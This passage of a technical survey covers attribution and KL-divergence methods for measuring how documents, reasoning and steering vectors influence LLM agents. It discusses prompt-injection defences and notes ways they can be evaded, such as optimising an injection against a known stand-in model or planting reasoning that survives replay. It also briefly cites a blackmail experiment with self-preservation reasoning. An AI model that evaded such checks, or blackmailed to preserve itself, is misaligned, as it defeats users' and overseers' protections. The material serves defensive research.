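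AttriBoT also speeds up scoring without changing models. Contexts that are identical up to the deleted sentence can share the computation for that part, which made scoring about 1.6 times as fast and changed the results only through rounding. Another method scores whole paragraphs first, then scores individual sentences only in the most important paragraphs. This assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and the two had a correlation of 0.97. The assumption would fail for a paragraph that stated the same fact in two sentences, since each would score zero when deleted alone. The fastest combinations of methods were more than 300 times as fast as ordinary leave-one-out.

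*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to tool calls by commercial agents. Its defence against prompt injection computes leave-one-out scores for the user's request and for each tool result, divides them by the length of the call, and intervenes if a tool result scores higher than the request. The agents ran on models such as Gemini, whose interfaces typically don't allow this kind of scoring, so Gemma 3 12B computed the scores instead. Kim and colleagues cite AttriBoT's correlations to support this substitution. AttriBoT measured those correlations on question answering, between models in the same family, so they don't establish that Gemma's scores for a tool call match Gemini's.

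Kim and colleagues tested the substitution with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, using stand-ins of several sizes from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Ministral families and measuring how many attacks still succeeded. Models above 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, those above 12 billion caught nearly all, and Gemma models offered the best balance of speed and security. These results show that the stand-ins were useful for the defence, but not that their scores were accurate, because the defence depends only on which of two scores is higher, and injected commands may produce a large gap between them in almost any capable model. They also warn that an attacker who knows which model is the stand-in could optimise an injection to evade it, and they advise keeping the model's identity secret.

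In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) use open models to predict whether an agent's tool call is correct. One of their scores is the log-probability of the call's argument values given the full input, minus their log-probability with the user's request withheld. This is a log-probability shift for the user's request, computed with an open model in place of the agent's own.

Accuracy here is the chance that a correct call scores higher than an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.50. On one set of function calls, with Qwen3-32B as the stand-in, the shift reached an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.79 for three agents, which was 0.07 to 0.28 higher than the agents' self-reported confidence achieved. On a set of nested calls, where the output of one call feeds into another, the shift reached only 0.554.

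Resampling the agents was less informative for two models from another family, because they repeated the same call in 94 to 96% of cases. Agreement among five samples predicted correctness with an accuracy of 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for the stand-in's scores. Repetition also limits estimates of a shift based on counts, because a handful of identical samples is too few to tell a probability of 0.95 from one of 0.9999.

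Zhao and colleagues also compared stand-ins of 14 and 32 billion parameters. When the score was the log-probability of the call, the two sizes differed by less than 0.015 in all six comparisons. When the score was the difference in log-probability between two contexts, the smaller model did worse by 0.04 to 0.05 in both comparisons. Two sizes and two comparisons are thin evidence, but they suggest that a stand-in large enough to judge whether a call is likely may still be too small to measure a shift.

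These accuracies measure how well the shifts predict correctness, and Zhao and colleagues don't test whether the stand-in's shifts match the agents' own. A score can predict errors well without measuring what the agent depended on. For example, if an agent invents an account number that appears nowhere in the request, a stand-in will detect that the request doesn't support it, whatever led the agent to write it.

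A stand-in's shift measures how much the stand-in depends on the context. Suppose the note raises the agent's probability of booking Friday from 0.001 to 0.15, and the stand-in's from 0.10 to 0.30. The stand-in's shift is 1.10 nats, far below the agent's 5.01. A stand-in can also overestimate the agent's shift. If the agent was trained to ignore commands in retrieved notes and the stand-in was not, the stand-in may show a large shift for a booking that the agent would have made without the note.

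The two log-probabilities must also come from the same model. Some interfaces return probabilities for the tokens the model generates but don't score text that the analyst supplies. If the analyst then takes the first term from the agent and the second from a stand-in model, the result will include every difference between the two models as well as the effect of the context.

A report based on a stand-in should therefore name the model that did the scoring. The analyst can test the stand-in's relevance on a sample of cases by running the agent itself in both contexts and checking whether the actions with large shifts under the stand-in become more frequent. This check would also miss actions that are rare in both contexts, because it relies on counts.

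## Influence that passes through earlier reasoning and actions

Much of an agent's context is text it wrote earlier. A document it read at step 2 may have shaped its reasoning at step 3 and its search at step 4, and all of that text is still in the context at step 10. Deleting only the document leaves the reasoning and search in place, so the log-probability shift at step 10 measures what the document adds to a context it may already have influenced.

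Suppose the scheduling assistant reads the note, reasons in writing, and books Friday only if it settled on Friday in that reasoning. The invented figures below give the same overall probabilities as before.

| | With the note | Without the note | Shift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning settles on Friday | 0.1515 | 0.00102 | 5.00 |
| Books Friday, once the reasoning has settled on it | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
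| Books Friday overall | 0.15 | 0.001 | 5.01 |

Once Friday appears in the reasoning, the booking is almost certain with or without the note. An analyst who kept the reasoning, deleted the note and recomputed the booking's log-probability would find a shift of 0.01 nats and might conclude that the note had no influence.

### Direct and total influence

Let $r$ be the reasoning that the agent wrote between reading the document and taking action $a$. The direct shift keeps this reasoning fixed:

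$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}(a; r) = \log P(a \mid c, r) - \log P(a \mid c', r).$$

The total shift averages over reasoning that the agent writes afresh under each context:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}}(a) = \log \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(\cdot \mid c)}\big[P(a \mid c, r)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(\cdot \mid c')}\big[P(a \mid c', r)\big].$$

The direct shift shows whether the document still mattered at this step, given everything the agent had already written. The total shift measures how differently the agent would have acted if it had never read the document. An auditor who wants to know why the assistant booked Friday usually needs the total shift. If several steps separate the document from the action, $r$ also includes the tool calls and results in between.

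The total shift is harder to estimate. If the analyst samples a hundred reasoning traces without the note, there is about a 90% chance that none of them settles on Friday, in which case the estimated probability of a Friday booking is zero. The analyst can instead reuse traces written with the note, weighting each by the ratio of its probability without the note to its probability with it. This estimate is unbiased, but for long traces the weights vary so much that a few traces can dominate it.

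Scoring the reasoning and the booking together as one text takes only two passes and includes both routes. However, the score depends partly on the probability of the reasoning's exact wording, and the note may change that probability for reasons unrelated to the booking.

An analyst can also separate the routes by pairing reasoning written under one context with the other context. The table gives the probability of a Friday booking for each combination.

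| | Note present at the booking | Note absent at the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written with the note | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| Reasoning written without the note | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use this design to study hints in multiple-choice questions. If $p_h(x, r)$ is the probability of the hinted answer given prompt $x$ and reasoning $r$, and the subscript $h$ marks a prompt with the hint or reasoning written with it, the natural direct and indirect effects are

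$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, r) - p_h(x, r)\big], \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, r_h) - p_h(x, r)\big].$$

The note has a direct effect of 0.00001 and an indirect effect of 0.1475. Its total effect is 0.149, slightly more than their sum, because the note's presence at the booking has a larger effect when the agent has already settled on Friday in its reasoning.

### How much written reasoning carries

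Zaman and Srivastava mainly used a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, always one that the model had not originally chosen. They analysed reasoning that did not mention the hint. For all nine combinations of three small models and three sets of questions, the indirect effect differed significantly from zero, so the hint had changed the reasoning and thereby the answer. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect in some cases and smaller in others. A hint placed in the prompt's metadata acted mostly directly, while one conveyed by black squares next to the answers acted mostly through the reasoning. The language model used to find mentions of the hint detected only 31% of them, so some of the analysed reasoning may have mentioned it.

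Macar and colleagues traced how this influence builds up. They chose 40 exam questions on which a similar hint made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each question they took one piece of reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence, its first two sentences and so on into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times from each point. The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as they copied more sentences. Part of the influence may come from what the model leaves out, since "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint.

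Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured the same process in an agent choosing moves. The model gpt-oss-20b saw a text map of a small maze, reasoned, and then moved left, right, up or down. The researchers could measure the probabilities of the four moves at any point by interrupting the reasoning and forcing a choice. The move the agent eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter. The increase was nearly the same when they used only points before the reasoning first proposed a move. Reasoning can therefore make an action nearly certain before naming it, so deleting the sentence that names it would not restore the earlier uncertainty.

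Okcu and colleagues tested whether the reasoning itself caused the choice of move by combining the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they used. The move the agent had originally made with the displayed map had an average probability of 0.13 to 0.17.

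They also added a single sentence saying that the agent's second choice was correct. The table shows how often the agent's top choice switched to the suggested move.

| Probability of the eventual move before the sentence | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or higher | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the top choice in only 9.6% of cases, so most of these switches were due to what the sentence asserted. All the results come from one model and one maze layout.

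The handwritten sentences in Macar and colleagues' blackmail experiment had far less effect than Okcu and colleagues' sentence, but unlike that sentence, they didn't name an answer. Okcu and colleagues also forced a choice immediately, while Macar and colleagues let the model continue reasoning. A forced choice may therefore overstate how much an edit would change a complete run.

Deleting a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may write it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore regenerate the text until the idea no longer appears. They then compute the KL divergence from the distribution of outcomes without the idea to the distribution with it. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their divergence was only 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

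Written reasoning doesn't always carry much influence. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, altered models' internal states at the reasoning tokens and found that, in some cases, this hurt performance barely more than a matched control did. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) corrupts one step of the reasoning and makes the model continue from there. How much the corruption affects the answer depends on the task's difficulty, and a model trained for reasoning was better at keeping the error from spreading. If the reasoning has no effect on the action, the direct and total shifts are the same.

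### Fixed replay and free reruns

In AttriGuard's survival test, He and colleagues keep the agent's past actions fixed because a free rerun can diverge from the original run for harmless reasons. If a rerun repeats each of the agent's choices 90% of the time with an unchanged context, only about 35% of reruns still match the original after ten steps. A defence that compared the two runs call by call would then raise many false alarms. AttriGuard's main ablation doesn't include a free rerun, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms the fixed history prevents.

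Keeping past actions fixed removes this drift, but the comparison then misses any influence that passes through those actions. AttriGuard tests the tool calls at every step, but the history it keeps also includes reasoning the agent wrote alongside those calls, which it doesn't test. Suppose a planted instruction leads an agent to write "I also need to forward the report to this address" while making a legitimate call, and the agent forwards the report at the next step. When AttriGuard replays that next step, it rewrites the planted instruction but keeps the agent's sentence, so the forwarding call may well reappear and pass the test.

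CausalArmor, by Kim and colleagues, deals with this route explicitly. After flagging a tool result, it cleans the result and replaces all the reasoning that followed with a placeholder, so the agent has to plan again from the request and the cleaned text. Averaged over all models and attacks, 0.29% of attacks succeeded with this masking and 1.75% without it. Agents also completed slightly more ordinary tasks with masking (75.11% compared with 74.61%). Cleaning the source therefore stopped most attacks, but a large part of what remained depended on reasoning the agent had already written.

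Free reruns can still measure total influence if the analyst runs the agent many times under each context and compares how often an action occurs, instead of matching one run with another. Drift then occurs in both sets of runs. Longer tasks require more computation, and rare actions again require very large samples.

Free reruns also make it harder to identify the same action in two runs. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text game in which an agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In another scene the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Methods that infer the random noise behind the first choice and reuse it in the second scene raise the probability of the token "2", so they predict that a cautious agent will become reckless.

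Pona and colleagues instead describe the action by a feature that keeps its meaning across scenes, such as whether it is cautious. They infer what this feature would have been in the new scene, then choose among the actions in that scene that fit it. The method requires only samples from the model. On a text-game benchmark and two text-generation tasks, their counterfactuals matched the original actions in meaning more consistently than token-level counterfactuals.

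The same problem affects log-probability shifts. If the assistant picks from a numbered list of free slots, option 2 may be Friday in one run and Tuesday in another. Scoring the token "2" under both contexts would compare two different bookings, so the analyst must work out which tokens mean "book Friday" in each run.

### Tracing an action back to its source

*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) adds the parts of an agent's history one at a time, in their original order, and measures how much each changes the likelihood of the final action. The gain from part $i$ is $g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}$, where $\psi_i$ is the action's score given the first $i$ parts.

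Suppose that scoring the scheduling assistant's booking without any reasoning before it gives the overall probabilities, 0.001 without the note and 0.15 with it. The note then raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.15, and the reasoning that settles on Friday raises it to 0.99.

| Part of the history | Gain when added in order (nats) | Leave-one-out score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Note | 5.01 | 0.01 |
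| Reasoning that settles on Friday | 1.89 | 1.89 |

Adding the parts in order gives the note credit for influence that later passes through the reasoning. But like context length probing, the method uses only one order, so the first of two redundant documents gets all the credit.

*Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence backwards through an agent's earlier statements and actions. In one conversation, an agent told a user that travel insurance would provide a full refund. Ordinary attribution traces this claim only as far as the agent's earlier statement that the user was eligible. Tokengeist also applies attribution to that earlier statement, and shows that it combined a health reason the user gave with an insurance field in a tool result. The agent had obtained that result through a series of lookups that began with the user's ID. An auditor can therefore see the original sources as well as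 the intermediate text that repeated them.

### The KL divergence of a whole run

A KL divergence can also cover everything the agent does from start to finish. Let $\tau$ be a complete run, with observations $o_0, o_1, \dots$ and actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$, and let $h_t$ be the history before action $a_t$. Here an action includes any reasoning the agent writes. Let $\pi(a \mid h)$ be the agent's action distribution given the full history, and let $\pi_0(a \mid h)$ be the distribution when the harness deletes the document from that history. The probability of a run is

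$$P(\tau) = p(o_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, E(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),$$

where $E$ is the probability that the environment returns a particular observation. $P_0(\tau)$ is the same product with $\pi_0$ in place of $\pi$. The environment responds to the same history and action in the same way in both cases, so its terms cancel:

$$\log \frac{P(\tau)}{P_0(\tau)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

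Averaging over runs with the document gives the KL divergence on the left. On the right, averaging each term over the actions the agent might take after history $h_t$ turns it into the divergence for that step. The result is the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h_t) \,\big\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid h_t)\big).$$

The histories come from runs with the document in the agent's context. Each term in the sum keeps the history fixed, as AttriGuard's replay does. The sum still includes the document's influence through earlier reasoning, because it counts the divergence at the step where the agent wrote that reasoning.

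In the scheduling example, if we count only whether the reasoning settles on Friday and whether the assistant books it, the reasoning step contributes 0.619 nats and the booking step 0.0005. An analyst who examined only the booking step would miss 99.9% of the divergence. The whole-run divergence of 0.620 nats is slightly larger than the 0.614 nats for the booking outcome alone, because it also includes changes in reasoning that don't affect the outcome. In a real run, the whole-run divergence can include many harmless changes in wording or in the order of steps.

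Measuring the divergence requires running the agent. To compare many agents without doing so, Fujikawa and colleagues use a shared set of recorded runs. Each agent scores every recorded action, and they subtract the agent's mean log-probability from its scores. If $D^2$ is the mean squared difference between two agents' adjusted scores and $\bar{T}$ is the average number of steps in a run, their estimate is

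$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0) \approx \frac{\bar{T}}{2} D^2.$$

When every shift $\Delta$ is small, the KL divergence, which is the mean shift over actions drawn from $P$, is about half the mean squared shift. This follows because the average of $e^{-\Delta}$ over those actions is exactly 1 when both distributions allow the same actions, and $e^{-\Delta} \approx 1 - \Delta + \Delta^2/2$ for small $\Delta$.

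Fujikawa and colleagues prove error bounds under two assumptions. The two agents must allow the same actions, with similar probabilities, at every relevant history, and the recorded runs must resemble those the agents would produce themselves. The approximation can fail badly for large shifts. For the scheduling note, half the variance of the shifts is 1.71 nats, almost three times the true divergence of 0.636 nats.

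The estimate was tested on eight models playing a text-based household game, where the divergence could also be measured directly. Across the 28 pairs of models, the estimated and measured divergences had a correlation of 0.90 and a rank correlation of 0.95, but the estimate was too high by a median factor of 7.5. A second version, which added up each run's scores before comparing agents, was too high by a factor of 74. The maps are useful for ranking differences between agents, but they don't give reliable values in nats. The test compared different models rather than one model with and without a document. The formula would also cover the comparison with and without a document, but a document that strongly changes a few actions would violate the assumption of small shifts.

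### Influence on future plans

Agents with long histories sometimes have to discard part of them, which raises the question of which past steps will affect what the agent does next. Dixit, Bastos and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, treat each past step as a unit, called a span, that contains its reasoning, action and observation. For a history $H$, a goal $g$ and a future plan $Y$, the utility of span $s_i$ is

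$$U(s_i) = \mathrm{KL}\big( P(Y \mid H, g) \,\big\|\, P(Y \mid H \setminus s_i, g) \big).$$

This measure allows different continuations but keeps the rest of the history fixed. If the assistant's later reasoning states that everyone is free on Friday, the span containing the note may have almost no utility. That result is correct for someone shortening the history, because the remaining text still contains the fact, but it would be misleading as an account of where the fact came from.

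Computing the divergence would require the probabilities of all future plans with and without each span, so FOCUS uses a substitute that needs less computation. A draft model writes several plans for the rest of the task and lists the spans that each planned step depends on. The score $\hat{u}_i$ is the share of plans that cite span $i$, and FOCUS keeps the spans whose scores reach a threshold. The draft model then reviews the other spans and restores any whose loss could cause repeated mistakes, such as a failed login that no plan would cite.

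The link between citations and KL divergence comes from splitting the average shift into two parts. Let $u_i$ be the probability that the future plan depends on span $i$. Dixit and colleagues assume that deleting the span can only make plans that depend on it less likely and other plans more likely. The average shift is then positive for the first group and negative or zero for the second. If the average for the first group is at most $m_{\max}$, then

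$$U(s_i) \le m_{\max}\, u_i.$$

Spans that future plans rarely need therefore have little utility, but the bound can be computed in nats only if $m_{\max}$ is known. The bound applies to the estimated scores only if the draft model also cites what the agent itself would need. Separately, the utilities of the retained spans add up to roughly the information they provide about the future, provided that spans interact only weakly.

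The bound doesn't guarantee that citations rank spans correctly. Many plans may cite an identifier that the agent could easily look up again, while few cite a failed payment that should stop it from retrying. Redundancy is also a problem. Dixit and colleagues note that two spans containing the same access token can each score near zero, because the plan needs only one of them. Under their definition, the pair's score can't exceed the sum of the two scores, so the bound would suggest that deleting both is safe. But deleting both would make plans that use the token less likely, so the bound's assumption fails even though those plans depend on neither span individually.

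The table shows results with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the draft model on two benchmarks, AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps) and OfficeBench (office work). Peak context is in thousands of tokens.

| History kept | AppWorld success | AppWorld peak context | OfficeBench success | OfficeBench peak context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 56.0% | 9.93 | 76.8% | 7.27 |
| Cited spans | 56.5% | 6.50 | 78.9% | 3.81 |
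| Cited and rescued spans | 64.9% | 8.37 | 77.9% | 4.20 |

Keeping only the cited spans shortened the context by 35 to 48% without lowering success on either benchmark, so the cited spans contained much of what the agent needed. On AppWorld, the rescued spans accounted for most of the improvement over the full history, which suggests that rarely cited spans can matter a lot. The differences on OfficeBench are small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 95 tasks, in which case 78.9% and 76.8% would be two tasks apart.

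On OfficeBench, task success rose from 71.6% with one plan to 77.9% with three, then fell to 74.7% with five or ten, even though more plans should make the citation scores more precise. The fall amounts to about three tasks, so it may be due to chance. Task success is also an indirect test of the scores, because an agent can succeed after its plans have changed, and a shorter history may help it regardless of which spans remain.

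## Steering through a model's internal activations

Text isn't the only way to influence an agent. Activation steering leaves the context unchanged and alters the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that its layers compute for each token. At a chosen layer, the software replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is its strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, describe a common way to find such a vector. Run the model on texts that show a trait and on texts that don't, average the activations within each group, and subtract one average from the other.

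Let $P_0$ be the action distribution without the vector and $P_\alpha$ the distribution with it at strength $\alpha$. $\mathrm{KL}(P_\alpha \,\|\, P_0)$ measures the vector's effect in the same units as the effect of a note or document. Suppose the scheduling assistant has no note, each action is one token, and a vector adds 1 to the logit of the Friday booking per unit of strength without changing the other logits. At a strength of 5.17, the probability of a Friday booking rises from 0.001 to 0.15, as it did with the note. The divergence is 0.614 nats for the vector and 0.636 for the note. The note has the larger divergence because it also changed the relative probabilities of the other three actions, which the vector leaves unchanged.

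An instruction in the prompt changes activations too. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a kind of activation steering whose strength varies from token to token, whereas many steering methods add the same vector at every position.

### Small and large strengths

If the vector adds $\alpha\delta_a$ to the logit of each action $a$, the new probabilities are

$$P_\alpha(a) = \frac{P_0(a)\, e^{\alpha \delta_a}}{\sum_b P_0(b)\, e^{\alpha \delta_b}}.$$

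The KL divergence is zero at $\alpha = 0$ and never negative, so its curve has a minimum there and its slope is zero. For small strengths, the squared term therefore dominates:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\alpha \,\|\, P_0) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \mathrm{Var}_{P_0}(\delta).$$

Doubling a small steering strength roughly quadruples the divergence. The formula contains a variance because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The table compares the approximation with the exact divergence for the Friday vector and for a similar vector that raises the logit of a Tuesday booking, which has probability 0.60 before steering.

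| Strength | Friday vector, exact (nats) | Friday vector, approximate | Tuesday vector, exact (nats) | Tuesday vector, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000053 | 0.0000050 | 0.00118 | 0.00120 |
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.095 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.509 | 0.012 | 0.484 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.43 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 12 |

The approximation uses only the unsteered probabilities. It underestimates the effect of the Friday vector because it treats Friday bookings as rare even after steering has made them common. It overestimates the effect of the Tuesday vector because the probability of a Tuesday booking can't exceed 1, which limits the divergence to 0.511 nats.

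In a real model, the vector usually enters at an intermediate layer, and the later layers transform it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, prove that for a small added vector $\delta h$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta h^\top G\, \delta h, \qquad G = J^\top H J.$$

The matrix $J$ describes how the final layer responds to a small change at the steered layer, and $H$ describes how the output probabilities respond to the final layer. The approximation's error shrinks with the cube of the vector's length. Swapping the two distributions does not change the squared term. In GPT-2 Small, the eigenvalues of $G$, which measure the model's sensitivity in different directions, spanned more than six orders of magnitude. Two short vectors of equal length can therefore produce divergences that differ by a factor of a million, so a vector's length is a poor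 predictor of its influence.

Transformers rescale their activations before computing the output, so a very strong steering vector outweighs everything else in them. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the steering strength grows, the logits approach values that depend on the vector but not on the prompt. An agent steered this strongly would ignore the user's request and everything else in its context.

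On ordinary web text, the prediction loss rose roughly with the square of the steering strength near zero, then levelled off. As the strength increased, the probabilities of most words related to the chosen concept peaked and then fell as probability concentrated on a few tokens, so a stronger vector can make a desired output less likely.

### Limiting the strength

Because the effect of a given strength varies so much, some methods set a limit on the KL divergence and choose a strength that stays within it. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) do this in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* to shorten a model's written reasoning. They took 50 mathematics questions, each with a wordy and a concise solution, and averaged the difference in activations at the end of the two solutions. They add the resulting vector at every step of generation, with a strength meant to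 keep $\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_\alpha)$ for the next token at or below 0.001 nats.

To find that strength, they derive an upper bound:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_\alpha) \le \tfrac{1}{4} a^2 \alpha^2 + \tfrac{1}{4} a L \alpha^3 + \tfrac{1}{16} L^2 \alpha^4.$$

Here $a$ is how strongly the logits respond to the vector at first, and $L$ bounds how quickly that response can change as the strength increases. If the response doesn't change, the largest strength allowed for a limit $\varepsilon$ is $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}/a$, so quadrupling the limit doubles the strength. Azizi and colleagues set $a$ to the median over their calibration examples. About half of those examples respond more strongly, so the limit isn't guaranteed to hold for every token.

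On the MATH-500 benchmark, the vector cut the average reasoning length of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 3,984 tokens to 1,543, while accuracy went from 88.8% to 89.0%. Prompting the model for short drafts cut the length to 1,852 tokens, with 88.2% accuracy. When Azizi and colleagues varied the steering strength, accuracy eventually fell sharply, and the strength set using the KL limit was close to where the fall began.

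A limit of 0.001 nats can allow such a large change because it applies to each token separately. Over 3,984 tokens, the allowance adds up to almost 4 nats. The limit also allows large changes to the probability of rare actions. The document that raised a payment's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand had a divergence of 0.00099 nats in this direction, so a vector with the same effect would also stay within the limit.

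*Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies a KL limit to agents that learn from past attempts. The method compares activations from successful and failed runs, or from useful and wasted steps within a failed run. For a new task, the system retrieves the eight most similar past tasks and extracts a steering vector from their stored activations. It then tries several strengths and keeps the largest one whose next-token divergence stays below a threshold. Because the system measures the divergence directly, it doesn't need a bound.

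They compared the vectors with workflows, which are written procedures placed in the agent's context. The table shows average scores across four benchmarks covering household tasks, shopping, science experiments and a grid world.

| Model | No memory | Text workflows | Steering vectors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3-4B | 22.60 | 32.68 | 28.87 | 34.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.14 | 34.23 | 31.39 | 37.60 |
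| Qwen3-8B | 30.63 | 37.90 | 36.32 | 41.89 |

Text did better than vectors on average, and combining them did best, though not on every benchmark. For example, adding vectors to the workflows lowered MiniCPM3-4B's shopping score from 54.97 to 51.21. The scores don't measure whether text or vectors moved the action distribution further. An analyst would have to compute the divergence of each from the same agent with no memory.

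*Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) describes KL-then-steer, a method that changes the model instead of limiting the steering vector. It trains a model on harmless requests while adding steering vectors of random strength to its activations, and minimizes the average KL divergence between the steered model's outputs and the original model's. The model learns to answer ordinary requests normally even when steered, so operators can later steer it on suspicious requests with fewer side effects. Compared with the original Llama-2-chat-7B, the best version prevented 44% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and was almost as helpful on harmless requests.

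### Trading reward against divergence

A fixed limit allows any change below it and none above it. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, instead make each nat of divergence count against the benefit of steering. They add a separate vector $u_t$ at each position $t$ of a response, just before the model computes its logits, and look for the vectors that maximise

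$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_u}\big[R(y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(P_u \,\|\, P_0).$$

$R(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, such as the share of tests that a program passes, and $\lambda$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. The divergence is again a sum of next-token divergences, averaged over responses that the steered model writes.

Improving the vectors step by step requires the gradient of this sum, which is hard to estimate. Changing $u_t$ alters the distribution at position $t$, and that part of the gradient has an exact formula for any given preceding text. But it also alters which tokens the model writes there, and so changes the text that all later distributions depend on. Estimating this indirect part of the gradient requires sampling whole responses, and the estimates can be very noisy.

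Entesari and colleagues therefore replace the divergence with a quadratic penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t u_t^\top \bar{F}_t u_t$. For a given text, the penalty at one position is half the variance of the changes in the logits, as in the small-strength formula above. The matrix $\bar{F}_t$ is an average over texts written by the unsteered model, which they estimate once and reuse throughout the search. The gradient of the penalty is $\bar{F}_t u_t$. They prove that for a fixed response length, the error in this gradient shrinks with the square of the vectors' size, so the method is accurate for small vectors but has no guarantee for large ones.

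The search repeatedly samples responses, raises the probability of those with above-average rewards, applies the penalty, and returns the best response sampled. The main comparison was with best-of-N, which draws the same number of responses without steering and keeps the best. On preference and coding tasks with models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters, the new method had the highest average reward in six of seven settings, including one tie with best-of-N. An earlier steering method, AISP, had the highest in the seventh.

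Entesari and colleagues also measured divergence on 100 preference prompts with the smallest model. They summed the next-token divergences along responses generated by the unsteered model.

| Method | Reward | Total length of the vectors | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic KL penalty | 9.60 | 339.9 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 474.6 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,631.7 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | – | – |
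| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459.3 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 48.3 | 0.92 |

The quadratic penalty cut the divergence by 71% compared with no penalty, although the vectors were only 28% shorter. The reward was also slightly higher, so much of the unpenalised change evidently wasn't needed to obtain it. The remaining divergence of 47.5 nats is still large, averaging at least 0.09 nats per token over responses of at most 512 tokens, so the small-vector guarantee may not apply.

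The measurement also leaves out part of the effect, because steered responses may include text that the unsteered model would rarely write, where the divergence could be larger or smaller. The same model supplied both the reward during the search and the final scores on this task, so some of the gain may come from exploiting that model's quirks.

### Size, direction and value

KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss". They kept pairs where Qwen3-8B called a tool for one verb but answered in text for the other, then averaged the difference in activations over 300 pairs to get a "tool-call vector".

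On 200 new pairs, adding the vector to "discuss" requests raised the share of tool calls from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from "write" requests lowered the share from 100% to 0%. The logit of the token that opens a tool call rose by 7.39 when the vector was added and fell by 7.48 when it was subtracted. Both changes would have a positive KL divergence, but the log-probability shifts of the tool-call token have opposite signs.

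The same vector, with its length adjusted, also switched every tested decision about web searches, database queries and emails, while a random vector of equal length switched none. The effect was weaker in long customer-service conversations with many tools, where subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of tool calls and adding it produced calls in 70.0% of turns where the agent had replied in text. Gong and colleagues didn't test whether the agent chose the right tool or filled in the right arguments, so these figures measure only control over the decision to call a tool.

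The prompt has a similarly strong effect on this decision. With neutral requests, the average probability of a tool call was 0.85 under the full prompt and 0.0000006 without the template showing the call format. The shift between these averages is 14.1 nats.

Steering may also cause unintended changes. To measure these, Wang and colleagues remove the words that the steering is meant to affect, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and compute the KL divergence between the distributions before and after steering. They tested this on changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". Their steering method uses $G$ to find a direction that changes the verb form while disturbing the output as little as possible. On GPT-2 Small, five existing methods caused between 1.4 and 6.5 times as much unintended divergence as their method (medians) for the same change in verb form. The approach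 requires a list of intended changes, which is harder to write for an agent's plans than for verb endings.

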